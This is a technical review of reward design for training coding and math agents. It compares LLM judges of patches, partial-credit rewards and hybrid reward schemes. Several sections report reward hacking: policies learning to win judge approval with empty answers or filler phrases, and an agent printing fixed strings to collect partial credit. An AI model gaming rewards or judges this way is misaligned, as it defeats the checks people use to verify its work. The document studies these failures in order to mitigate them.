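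They care most about wrong acceptances because sampling more answers can't compensate for them. If a share p of the answers is correct and a judge accepts every correct answer and a share α of the wrong ones, a randomly chosen accepted answer is correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)α). If 30% of the answers are correct, roughly the share among the patches that Xu and colleagues sampled, and the judge accepts 20% of the wrong ones, success would be limited to 68%, however many patches the policy writes. Most of those patch labels are negative, the opposite of PRM800K, so a classifier trained on them would be more likely to reject too many patches than to accept too many.

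None of these projects trained a reward model on patches for whole repositories, the setting in which Xu and colleagues made their claim. Pairs are easier to build from short programs, because the test suites run quickly and a trainer can sample dozens of solutions to a problem until some pass and some fail. For a software issue, each patch takes a lot of compute, and a trainer may generate eight that all pass or all fail, which leaves no usable pair. Xu and colleagues instead kept the pass-fail labels and had their judge read several patches for an issue together.

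## Training a model to judge patches, singly or in groups

A judge model reads a patch and gives a verdict without running any code, so it can supply a reward where tests are slow or missing. In Xu and colleagues' data, 71.89% of the qualifying pull requests appear to have no tests. Their paper gives 28.11% as the share of issues with tests in one passage and as the share without tests in another, but the appendix supports the first reading. A project may still have older tests, but those mostly show whether a patch breaks something, not whether it resolves the issue.

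Speed is another reason to use a judge. Testing the developers' own fixes for SWE-bench Verified took Xu and colleagues an average of 50 seconds per issue on a 64-core server, while R4P took at most one second. That comparison doesn't account for the graphics processors that R4P runs on. Patches written by models can take much longer to test, because some contain infinite loops. When Xu and colleagues trained a coding agent, 29 of 49 validation runs hit a 30-minute time limit.

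But a judge has to infer the behavior that tests check by running the code. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that judging without execution can be less reliable, and that such judges sometimes react to a patch's style instead of its function.

### Four patches in one prompt

R4P takes an issue and four candidate patches as input, without tests, a reference patch or any record of how an agent produced each candidate. It is prompted to compare the patches, reason in writing and finish with the numbers of the correct ones. It can name any subset, including all four or none, which makes 16 possible answers. Its verdicts are therefore absolute, unlike those of a pairwise preference model, which can't reject both patches.

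The reward is the share of the four patches that R4P judges correctly, or 0 if the answer isn't in the required format. In the `kernS` example, where patches A and B are correct and C and D are wrong, the answer "A and B" earns 1. Adding C to the list lowers the reward to 0.75, naming no patch earns 0.5, and naming only C and D earns 0.

Xu and colleagues built the training data from 2,438 issues in SWE-Gym, a collection of Python issues with working test environments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote six patches for each issue, and the tests labelled them. Six patches can form 15 groups of four, so the data could yield up to 36,570 groups. From these, they selected 7,599 in which correct and incorrect patches were roughly balanced. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with GRPO for 225 steps, with 16 sampled answers per group and no KL penalty. They chose this model over the newer Qwen3 because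 Qwen3's reasoning ran to around 32,000 tokens.

Reading patches together gives the judge context that a single patch lacks. If two patches change the same line differently, the difference draws attention to a possible bug. If they change different files, the judge sees code in each that the other leaves out. R4P's accuracy approached 90% when the patches in a group were either very similar or very different, and was lower in between.

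### How accurate the verdicts are

For each of 335 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the test set contains four patches written by four different agents. Of the 1,340 patches, 669 are correct, so a judge that always answered "fail" would be right 50.1% of the time. In the table, accuracy is the share of individual verdicts that are right. F1 combines the share of accepted patches that are correct with the share of correct patches that the judge accepts. Exact match is the share of groups in which all four verdicts are right.

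| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 62.4% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 56.5% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| R4P | 72.2% | 63.3% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.6% | 62.4% | 30.4% |
| o3 | 71.5% | 57.4% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, four patches together | 61.9% | 44.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one patch at a time | 55.9% | – | – |

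Showing the untrained model four patches at once added 6.0 points of accuracy, and reinforcement learning added another 10.3. The sampling error on each accuracy figure is at least 1.2 points, so R4P, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar accuracy, while GPT-5 is probably ahead. Xu and colleagues point out that R4P beats every other model on F1 and exact match, but its exact-match lead over GPT-5 is only one group out of 335 (140 against 139). R4P was also trained on this answer format for 225 steps, and the general models were not.

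If R4P's errors were independent, an accuracy of 72.2% would give an exact-match rate of only about 27%. The actual rate is much higher, so the errors cluster in certain groups. R4P also repeats many of its errors. When Xu and colleagues asked it for 32 verdicts on each patch, all 32 agreed for 88.8% of patches. If accuracy in that experiment was the same as on the test set, R4P must have given at least 17% of patches the wrong verdict all 32 times. Voting can't correct these errors, and an agent trained on the verdicts could learn to exploit them.

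An issue from the web framework Django illustrates one such mistake. The code changed the variable `handler` before checking whether it needed to, and never changed it back. Patches 2 and 3 correctly kept the new value in a temporary variable. Patch 4 failed because it postponed the change until after other code had used the old value. R4P accepted patches 2, 3 and 4, on the incorrect reasoning that patch 4 made the change in time. Two Claude models each accepted only one of the two correct patches. If they rejected everything else, they also got three of the four verdicts right, so R4P's reward would give them the same score as R4P, even though R4P accepted a broken patch and they only missed a correct one.

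### An agent trained on the verdicts

Xu and colleagues then used R4P as the only source of reward for Mini-SE, an agent based on Qwen3-32B that can search and edit code but can't run it. Each patch earned 1 if R4P accepted it and 0 if not. The agent still learned from a pass-fail reward, and only the judge's training used the finer group score. Within 300 steps, Mini-SE's success rate on SWE-bench Verified reached 26.2%, ten percentage points above the original model. Its score on the real tests rose along with its reward, which suggests it wasn't mainly learning to fool the judge.

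R4P can also choose among finished patches. Mini-SE wrote 16 patches for each issue, and R4P discarded the ones it judged wrong, then picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. This raised the success rate to 32.8%.

The experiment doesn't include a matching agent trained on test results, so it doesn't show how much the judge's errors hurt the agent's performance. R4P's weights also stay fixed while the agent changes, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that its judgments may become less reliable as training continues. They advise against rewarding extremely short patches, because R4P's accuracy tends to rise with the number of edited lines. Following this advice would leave some good solutions unrewarded, since the right fix for a bug like the one in `kernS` may be only a line or two.

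### Lucky guesses and unstable training

The claim that pass-fail rewards make training unstable is based on comparing a judge trained on one patch at a time with one trained on four together. Xu and colleagues report that training on single patches was "highly unstable" and that its best result barely beat supervised training on the labels. With four patches, accuracy rose smoothly. They show one training curve for each format and report no repeated runs, so it's unclear how much of the difference would appear again. They also didn't measure reward hacking separately, for example by counting correct verdicts with faulty reasoning or checking how often the judge gave the same verdict regardless of the patch.

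The group version also gives the judge more information, requires more verdicts and uses a finer reward, all at once. A useful control would show the judge four patches but give it a reward of 1 only when all four verdicts are right. If that version also trained smoothly, the extra context would be a better explanation than the finer reward.

The original paper called the binary reward "very easy to hack", but the 2026 revision says binary rewards are "easily obtained by chance without sound reasoning". The revised wording fits better, although it describes a different problem from sparsity. On balanced labels, a judge that guesses is right half the time, so the reward for each verdict carries one bit of information, the most a binary reward can carry. But that bit shows only whether the guess was lucky, so it can't help training distinguish good reasoning from bad.

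A simple model gives an idea of how common lucky guesses might be. Suppose that a judge knows the correct verdict for a share q of patches and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

q + (1 − q)/2

The untrained model's 55.9% accuracy on single patches corresponds to a q of about 12%. If so, about 79% of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses, and training would reinforce whatever reasoning came before them.

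Over enough rollouts, training favours sound reasoning over guessing, because sound reasoning earns a reward of 1 and guessing earns 0.5 on average. But each update is noisy, since about half the guesses get the same reward as a well-reasoned verdict.

Averaging over four patches reduces this noise. If a judge guesses each verdict independently, its expected reward is still 0.5, but the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to √(0.25/4), or 0.25. To see the effect on training, suppose that in half of a large set of rollouts the judge reasons soundly and always gives correct verdicts, while in the other half it guesses.

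| Measure | One patch | Four patches |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of that reward | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chance that a guesser earns the full reward | 50% | 6% |
| GRPO advantage of sound reasoning | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The average reward across all rollouts is 0.75 in both cases, so a guesser gets a positive advantage only if it earns the full reward. Grouping cuts the share of guessers that do from one half to one sixteenth.

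Grouping helps much less if every rollout guesses, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales the smaller noise back up. The guesses also have to be independent for grouping to reduce the noise. When all four patches are correct, a judge that randomly answers "all" or "none" earns 1 or 0, just as it would with a single patch.

For four independent guesses, the group score also carries less information, about 2.03 bits compared with four bits for separate scores on each verdict. Every token in the answer gets the same credit, so in the Django example, the false reasoning about patch 4 would share in the reward for the three correct verdicts. Giving each verdict its own reward and averaging over more rollouts might reduce the noise without rewarding the reasoning about one patch for verdicts on others, but Xu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

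Guessing can earn more reward when the labels are unbalanced. On R4P's original labels, always answering "fail" would have earned an average reward of about 0.70, so a judge whose reasoning was right 65% of the time could have increased its reward by ignoring the patches. Grouping doesn't remove this incentive, because a constant verdict earns the same average reward on four patches as on one. Balancing the labels removes it by lowering that average to 0.5.

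### Giving a single-patch judge more evidence

A judge can also do well with one patch at a time if it has enough information. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that reads the issue, the developers' own patch and one candidate patch. It writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else could break. Separate copies of the model then use read-only tools to search the repository for answers, and the judge uses what they find to reach a verdict of 0 or 1. The score is the probability of a 1.

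Zeng and colleagues train the judge with supervised learning. A stronger teacher model works through the same steps, and they keep only the examples whose final verdict matches the test result. They say this teaches the judge to reason instead of relying on lucky matches. But the filter checks only the verdict, so a teacher's random guesses on balanced labels would still pass half the time.

On patches for SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless reached an AUC of 81.0%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4 and 66.7% for DeepSWE's verifier, the best existing open-source one. On a second set covering several programming languages, Dockerless scored 72.1% and the best competing model 63.9%. These scores aren't comparable with R4P's accuracy, because AUC measures how well a judge ranks patches and because R4P works without the developers' patch.

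Zeng and colleagues also ran a comparison that the Mini-SE experiment lacked. They started several reinforcement learning runs from the same 9-billion-parameter agent and varied the source of the reward between runs. SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro are related benchmarks.

| Source of reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
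| DeepSWE's verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Training with the weaker verifier did not improve results on any benchmark. Training with Dockerless added 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.3 on Multilingual, compared with 1.8 and 3.6 for training with tests. On Pro, even tests added very little. The 0.4-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is two issues out of 500. The reward was not the only difference between the agents, because the one trained with tests could also use a working copy of each project during its attempts.

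Dockerless was at least as useful for choosing training examples. From 16,000 agent runs, Zeng and colleagues kept the 4,000 that it rated highest and trained the agent to imitate them. The agent then scored 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% when trained on a random 4,000 runs and 58.8% when trained on all 16,000.

Access to the tests can help even a judge that doesn't run them. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), models that saw the candidate patch, the reference patch and the test code predicted the real outcome with 80 to 87% accuracy in a single call. The models made some errors by assuming what a function did instead of tracing it. This approach also requires a written test, which most of the pull requests in R4P's survey lacked.

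### Choosing between finished patches

A developer with eight candidate patches may only need to find the best one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of judge on this task. A critic reads one patch and answers yes or no. A comparator reads two and names the better one or declares a tie. It sees each pair in both orders, and a patch wins only if the comparator chooses it both times. The patch with the most wins is the final choice.

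GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote eight patches for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. A patch chosen at random was correct 68.4% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 79.0%. The comparator alone reached 75.8%. Removing the patches that all five critics rejected before comparing the rest raised this to 76.4%, a difference of three issues. Keeping only the patches that all five accepted lowered the result to 76.0%, because some good patches were also removed. Comparing every pair once added about $0.07 to the $0.90 cost of generating the patches for an issue.

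Critics can fail by giving almost everything the same verdict. On SWE-bench patches, a critic based on Qwen3.6-27B accepted 94% of the correct patches but also 96% of the wrong ones. In a pool where 66.4% of patches were correct, like one that Sunkaraneni and colleagues used, it would be right about 64% of the time, slightly less often than if it accepted every patch.

A comparator based on the same model was weak too, but it improved with more information. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measure its usefulness as

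σ = (1 − t)(a − ½)

where t is the share of ties between a correct and an incorrect patch, and a is its accuracy when it makes a choice. Counting a tie as half right, its overall accuracy is ½ + σ. When it saw only the patches, it tied 32% of the pairs and got 56% of its choices right, so σ was 0.04. With access to the repository, it got 63% right and σ rose to 0.09. The share of issues solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6% on the same set of patches.

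Small advantages like this can add up over repeated comparisons if the errors are independent. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong majority after r votes is at most exp(−2rσ²). With an advantage of σ = 0.09, getting this bound below 5% takes about 185 votes on a single pair. More votes don't help a judge that misreads a patch the same way every time, and R4P's repeated errors suggest this is common.

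Critics also tend to give several candidates the same top score. On GSM-Plus, a set of mathematics word problems, this happened for 56% of problems with two candidates and 93% with eight. With eight candidates, the critic's choice was correct 62.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for a majority vote and 75.5% for the comparator. Ties are harmless when all the tied answers are correct, but here the critic also accepted about 35% of wrong answers.

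Pairwise comparison doesn't always help. On patches written by Gemma-4-31B, the comparator chose correctly 61.0% of the time, while taking the shortest patch gave 62.8%. On CommonGen, which requires writing sentences with a given set of concepts, using comparisons lowered success from 80.5% to 73.0%. A comparator also can't detect when every candidate is wrong, as happened on 21% of the issues in the GPT-5.4 nano experiment. R4P can reject all four patches in a group, so it can be used as a pass-fail reward. Given one correct and one incorrect patch, it chose correctly 69.8% of the time, slightly better than the reward models that Xu and colleagues tested.

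### Answers that fool a yes-no judge

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts can also learn to exploit the judge, which is a different problem from a judge earning its own reward by guessing. The clearest evidence of this exploitation comes from mathematics, where a judge often decides whether an answer matches a reference solution.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such judges can accept answers with no content, such as a lone punctuation mark or an opening phrase like "Thought process:" with nothing after it. The opening phrases usually caused more false passes. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on these judges, reports that a policy learned the trick on its own during training and ended up writing little more than such phrases.

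If a judge mistakenly accepts blank answers, GRPO can quickly teach the policy to give them. If a policy makes eight attempts at a problem it can't solve, and the judge accepts one blank answer and rejects seven real attempts, the blank answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get negative ones. If the policy later leaves every answer blank and the judge accepts them all, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't push the policy back towards real answers.

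*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) documents a similar failure in a GRPO run. By step 167, the policy was producing gibberish, and the judge justified accepting one answer by citing a number that wasn't in it. At step 169, the policy began producing empty answers that earned the full reward. Of the 216 false passes recorded in that run, 200 were for empty answers.

Better training makes judges harder to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes adding altered examples to the judge's training set (data augmentation) and reports a large reduction in false passes. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, hardening the judge cut the average number of false passes from 655 to 42 across ten training runs. The remaining false passes were harder to spot. For example, the judge still accepted an answer that correctly reduced sin 600° to sin 240° but then placed the angle in the wrong quadrant.

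A trainer can use a fixed rule to reject the crudest tricks before patches reach the judge. Xu and colleagues removed empty patches and those that changed only comments or tests from R4P's test set, so R4P's 72.2% accuracy doesn't show how it would handle such patches. A fixed rule would not have caught patch 4 in the Django example, which looked reasonable but did the right things in the wrong order.

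## Adding finer distinctions to the pass-fail reward

A finer reward can separate rollouts that a pass-fail reward scores the same. When all eight patches in a group fail, it can favour the one that came closest, and among patches that pass, it can favour the cleaner fix. Finer scores are easy to produce, but GRPO and related methods turn every difference in reward into a change in the policy, including differences that have nothing to do with fixing the bug.

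### Credit for each test passed

The simplest finer reward is the fraction of tests a patch passes, k/n if it passes k of n tests. In software repair, most tests already pass before the agent changes anything. Suppose the suite for the `kernS` issue has 50 tests, one for the reported crash and 49 that the old code already passes. The counts below are invented, but they fit what the policy's first four attempts did.

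| Attempt | Tests passed | GRPO advantage, pass-fail reward | GRPO advantage, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the wrong file | 49 | −0.58 | 0.64 |
| Makes `kernS` return nothing | 40 | −0.58 | −1.66 |
| Fixes the crash, breaks other inputs | 47 | −0.58 | 0.13 |
| Fixes the bug | 50 | 1.73 | 0.90 |

The patch to the wrong file does nothing for the user, yet it gets a positive advantage much larger than the near miss gets. The correct patch gets about half the advantage it had before. A trainer could count only the tests that the old code fails, which removes the credit for tests it already passes. But this issue has only one test that the old code fails, so the near miss would then get as much reward as the correct patch.

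In programming contests, the policy writes each program from scratch, so it gets less credit for doing nothing, but partial credit has had disappointing results there too. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments comparing a reward based on the share of tests passed with an all-or-nothing reward. They tested several base models, using both GRPO and leave-one-out advantages. Partial credit made the reward less sparse, but it didn't reliably lead to better final models.

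Li and colleagues give two reasons. The share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being fully correct. Partly correct programs in the same group can also push the parameters in conflicting directions, so their contributions cancel. For example, one program might handle only small inputs and another only positive numbers, and each might pass half the tests. Making both more likely would not necessarily bring the policy closer to a program that handles all inputs.

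A policy can also learn to earn partial credit without solving the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B on contest problems in Lua. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. The partial reward rose faster than the full one during training. The policy often announced a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". The trained models scored below the project's comparison model on two sets of Lua problems, and far below it on one.

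Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a program that earns 0.2 while the rest of its group earns 0 gets the same advantage as a fully correct program earning 1 would get in its place.

Agentica and Together AI chose all-or-nothing rewards to avoid this kind of problem when they trained DeepCoder in 2025 on the 24,000 problems that CodeScaler later used. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, they gave a reward of 1 only to code that passed all the sampled tests, because partial rewards could lead to reward hacking. The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* reports that when a problem had many tests, they sampled the 15 hardest. Requiring code to pass all of these tests makes a false pass less likely, but it also means that fewer solutions pass.

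An all-or-nothing reward doesn't necessarily prevent hacking, though the team's reason is plausible. In a direct comparison, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models hacked slightly later with credit per test than with all-or-nothing rewards, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Similarity to the developers' patch

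Most pull requests come without tests, but all of them come with the developers' own patch. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, reward a policy for writing something similar. An answer in the wrong format earns −1, and any other answer earns

R = 2M/T

where M is the number of matching characters that Python's standard text-comparison tool finds and T is the total number of characters in the two patches. Identical patches earn 1. Computing this takes almost no time and needs no working copy of the project.

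The formula compares text, so it can rank a wrong patch above a correct one. Suppose the developers' fix is the line `if x >= 0:`. The line `if x <= 0:` does nearly the opposite, but it earns 0.90 because nine of its ten characters match. The line `if not x < 0:` means the same as the original for any ordinary number but earns only 0.70. Correct patches also score higher the closer their text is to the developers' fix, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the policy from exploring fixes that work equally well but look different.

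The method nevertheless worked. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 1,600 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 issues per step. The prompt contained the full text of the relevant files, and the policy wrote its edits in a single answer. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but only by generating 500 patches per issue and choosing among them with the help of tests it also wrote.

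In a simpler evaluation, the model was given the right files and allowed one patch per issue. It solved 34.8% of the issues, compared with 29.6% for a version trained by imitation and 5.4% for the original model. Much of the gain over the original came from formatting, because the original produced a correctly formatted answer only 12.2% of the time.

To test the value of partial similarity, Wei and colleagues trained another version that earned 1 only for an exact match with the developers' patch. It reached 29.0%, and its average reward was still around zero at the end of training because real patches vary too much for exact matches to be common. The comparison shows that graded similarity is a better reward than exact matching, which is a far stricter rule than passing the tests. It did not include a reward from running the tests.

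### Adding a judge's score to the test result

A trainer who has tests can keep them and add a judge's score on top. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, train a judge to read an agent's whole rollout and its patch, and to answer YES if the patch resolves the issue. Its score s is the probability of YES relative to NO, a number between 0 and 1. The reward for the agent is

R = 1 + s, if the patch passes the tests

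R = s, if it fails

R = −0.5 + s, if the agent doesn't finish

With this reward, an agent based on Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified. With tests alone it solved 51.8%. The agent made one attempt at each issue, so the gap amounts to 15 issues out of 500. Results on four other benchmarks point the same way:

| Benchmark | Tests and judge | Judge only | Tests only | Poorly calibrated judge |
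|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 22.4% | 20.4% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7% | 33.0% | 33.3% | 21.0% |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0% | 18.8% | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Terminal Bench | 32.5% | 31.3% | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The judge alone did about as well as the tests, which is better than most judges did in earlier experiments. Training with it progressed faster early on and more slowly later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the judge's scores.

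Because s lies between 0 and 1, a patch that passes always earns more than one that fails, but the difference can be small. Suppose the judge gives a passing patch 0.05, a plausible failure 0.95 and two other failures 0.1 each. The rewards are then 1.05, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1. The training method here subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.11, 0.89, −1.00 and −1.00. Training therefore reinforces the plausible patch that failed the tests almost as strongly as the one that passed.

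### Two judges that choose equally well

Developers usually evaluate a judge by having it choose the best of several finished rollouts. Shum and colleagues found that this test is a poor predictor of how well the judge will work as a reward. Their early judge A raised an agent's success rate by 4.7 percentage points when choosing among rollouts, and judge B raised it by 4.5. When the judges were used as rewards, training with A led to steady improvement, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

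Choosing uses only the top score, while reinforcement learning uses them all. A's AUC was higher than B's by 0.095, so it ranked passes above failures more reliably. It was also about three times better calibrated. Shum and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error, which sorts rollouts into ten bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of successes:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |share of successes in bin m − average score in bin m|

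where nₘ is the number of rollouts in the bin and n the total. If rollouts with scores around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, their bin contributes a gap of 0.3.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the two properties, since B was worse on both. The judges' training data also differed. Both learned from 20,000 rollouts, but A's came from several models and several collections of issues, with two passes for every failure, while B's came from a single collection, with four failures for every pass.

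Other results in the same paper show that calibration can vary widely while selection hardly changes. With two passes per failure in the training data, one judge had a calibration error of 0.121 and its choices among 32 rollouts were right 71.0% of the time. With four failures per pass, the error rose to 0.299 and the choices were right 71.8% of the time. A judge trained mostly on failures learns that failure is more likely, which lowers all its scores but changes their order little.

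Shum and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a perfectly calibrated judge causes no systematic bias in the expected update. The argument is too strong. If 30% of patches pass and a judge scores every patch 0.3, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Conversely, halving all of a good judge's scores ruins its calibration but leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged, provided the judge is the only source of reward.

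Calibration matters more when a trainer adds the score to a test result, because the size of the score then determines how much it counts relative to a pass. Even so, poor ranking probably contributed at least as much as poor calibration to the collapse under judge B. The AUC is an imperfect measure of ranking because Shum and colleagues compute it over all issues together, which favours a judge that recognises easy issues.

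### Keeping scores within each outcome

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, limit a reward model's influence more tightly. Their method, HERO, first divides the answers to a mathematics problem into those that the verifier accepts and those that it rejects. Within each class it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If m is an answer's rescaled score, the reward is

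R = (1 − β) + 2βm, for an accepted answer

R = −α + 2αm, for a rejected one

With α and β set to 0.05, accepted answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05. For problems whose answers are hard to check, Tao and colleagues widen both ranges by raising α and β to 0.1.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two with answers that are hard to check, such as complicated formulas.

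| Training problems | Benchmarks | Verifier only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | Easily checked | 58.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Easily checked | Hard to check | 57.1% | 54.6% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easily checked | 47.4% | 55.1% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easily checked | 56.1% | 55.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 58.9% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

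HERO scores highest in every row. Training with the verifier alone worked worst when the problems were hard to check, leaving the model slightly below the 48.2% it had scored before reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues had picked those problems because the verifier rejected the answers sampled for them, so many correct answers probably received no reward. The reward-model-only scores on all four easily checked benchmarks are identical for training on hard-to-check and mixed problems, which may be a copying error.

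Averaging the two signals worked less well. Mixtures of the verifier and reward model at three different weights scored between 55.9% and 58.7% on the easily checked benchmarks, not meaningfully better than the verifier alone. When the reward model was used alone on the hard-to-check problems, its average score rose from below 5 to above 40, while the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to nearly zero by step 150. There was no such collapse on the easily checked problems.

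Finer rewards helped more for rejected answers than for accepted ones. On the easily checked benchmarks, accuracy was 59.4% with the pass-fail reward alone, 60.3% with finer rewards for accepted answers only, and 61.4% with finer rewards for rejected answers only. Using a reward model ten times as large made little difference, so score quality was apparently not the main limit.

HERO can't fully correct a false fail, where the verifier rejects a right answer. Such an answer can receive a reward of at most 0.05, far less than any accepted answer in its group. It benefits mainly when the verifier has rejected every answer in the group, because it can then receive the highest reward.

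### Letting the policy compare its own attempts

Wu and colleagues get the extra signal from the policy itself. In their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR), the tests first mark all the rollouts of an issue. The policy then compares pairs of rollouts that had the same outcome, which a preference model trained on test results has to leave out as ties. For each pair, the policy must pick a winner and rate its preference as slight, clear or strong.

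To compare two failed attempts, the judge is instructed to consider which made more progress towards the real bug, gathered more useful evidence and failed in a way that would be easier to recover from. The judge sees each action and a shortened version of its result, but not the agent's private reasoning. For eight failed attempts, a tournament schedule takes 20 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

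Wu and colleagues fit Bradley-Terry scores to the preferences within each outcome, with a penalty that keeps the scores finite and extra weight for strong preferences. They convert the scores into bonuses in several steps:

z = (score − average score) / standard deviation

u = sign(z) · tanh(max(|z| − 0.5, 0) / 0.5)

The second formula sets u to zero for any rollout within half a standard deviation of the average, so that it gets no bonus. For the others, the trainer subtracts their average u and divides by the largest absolute value that remains. The result, q, lies between −1 and 1. The final reward is

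R = 1 + a₁q for a pass, and R = a₀q for a failure, with a₀ + a₁ < 1

The condition on a₀ and a₁ ensures that every pass earns more than every failure. In the main experiments, a₀ is 0.15 and a₁ is 0, so the policy compares only failures and every pass earns 1.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified: tests only | SWE-bench Verified: BSR | SWE-bench-Live Lite: tests only | SWE-bench-Live Lite: BSR |
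|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

BSR was ahead in every comparison. On a third benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, its lead was between two and four successes in 267 attempts, too few to be strong evidence. Each figure averages three evaluations of one trained model, so the variation between training runs is unknown, and the larger model's gain of 1.1 points could well fall within it. The extra comparisons made training about 20% slower, but the extra time doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the 14B model did better after 270 steps with BSR than after 400 without it.

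Wu and colleagues gave failures random bonuses of the same size as BSR's, to check whether these might help a little by making the policy try more things. The 14B model then scored 30.9%, almost the same as with tests alone. It solved 42.8% of issues at least once in three attempts, compared with 45.0% with tests alone and 46.6% with BSR. So the content of the comparisons mattered, at least in this run.

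However, that content comes partly from the developers' patch, which the judge sees during training but the agent never does. Wu and colleagues intend the patch as context and tell the judge to ignore superficial similarity to it. The patch still shows which file the developers changed and what the fix was, which a judge without it would have to infer from two failed attempts. The experiments don't include a version without the patch, so they don't fully support the name "self-rewarding".

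The judge is also far from perfect. Every ten steps, Wu and colleagues compared 200 of its preferences with those of a stronger model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was generally around 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is complete agreement and random choices would score about 0.5. It declined somewhat late in training. Other ways of using the policy as a judge, such as ranking a whole group at once or grading each rollout against a checklist, brought no clear improvement in preliminary trials.

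### How a small bonus can have a full-sized effect

The effect of a 0.15 bonus, compared with that of the reward of 1 for a pass, depends on the advantage formula. If four patches for an issue all fail and their bonuses are 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is √(0.045/4), or about 0.106.

| Patch | Bonus | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
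| Best failure | 0.15 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Two in the middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst failure | −0.15 | −1.41 | −0.20 |

For comparison, a single pass among four attempts gets an advantage of 1.73 under GRPO and 1.00 under leave-one-out. GRPO would therefore push the policy towards the best failure almost as hard as towards a real solution, while leave-one-out would push it a fifth as hard. Wu and colleagues explain both formulas but train with leave-one-out, so their bonuses stay small in practice. Adding BSR to an ordinary GRPO run would give the best failures much more weight relative to passes.

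HERO does use GRPO. If a reward model gives four rejected answers scores of 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, their rewards are 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05, and their advantages are again 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A narrower range wouldn't change these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels α, which sets the range. The range matters only in groups with both accepted and rejected answers. With one accepted answer and three rejected ones spread over the same range, the advantages are 1.73, −0.45, −0.58 and −0.70, so the verifier's verdict affects them more than the reward model's scores do.

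HERO also multiplies all rewards for a problem by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easily checked benchmarks. Under the standard GRPO formula, however, a weight shared by the whole group cancels out of the advantages in the same way, so either their implementation differs from the standard one or the gain has another cause.

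Both methods also discard information about how much better one failure is than another. BSR gives Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1 the same bonuses as scores of 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, apart from rounding. A group whose scores barely differ can therefore produce as strong an update as a group with one near miss and one hopeless attempt.

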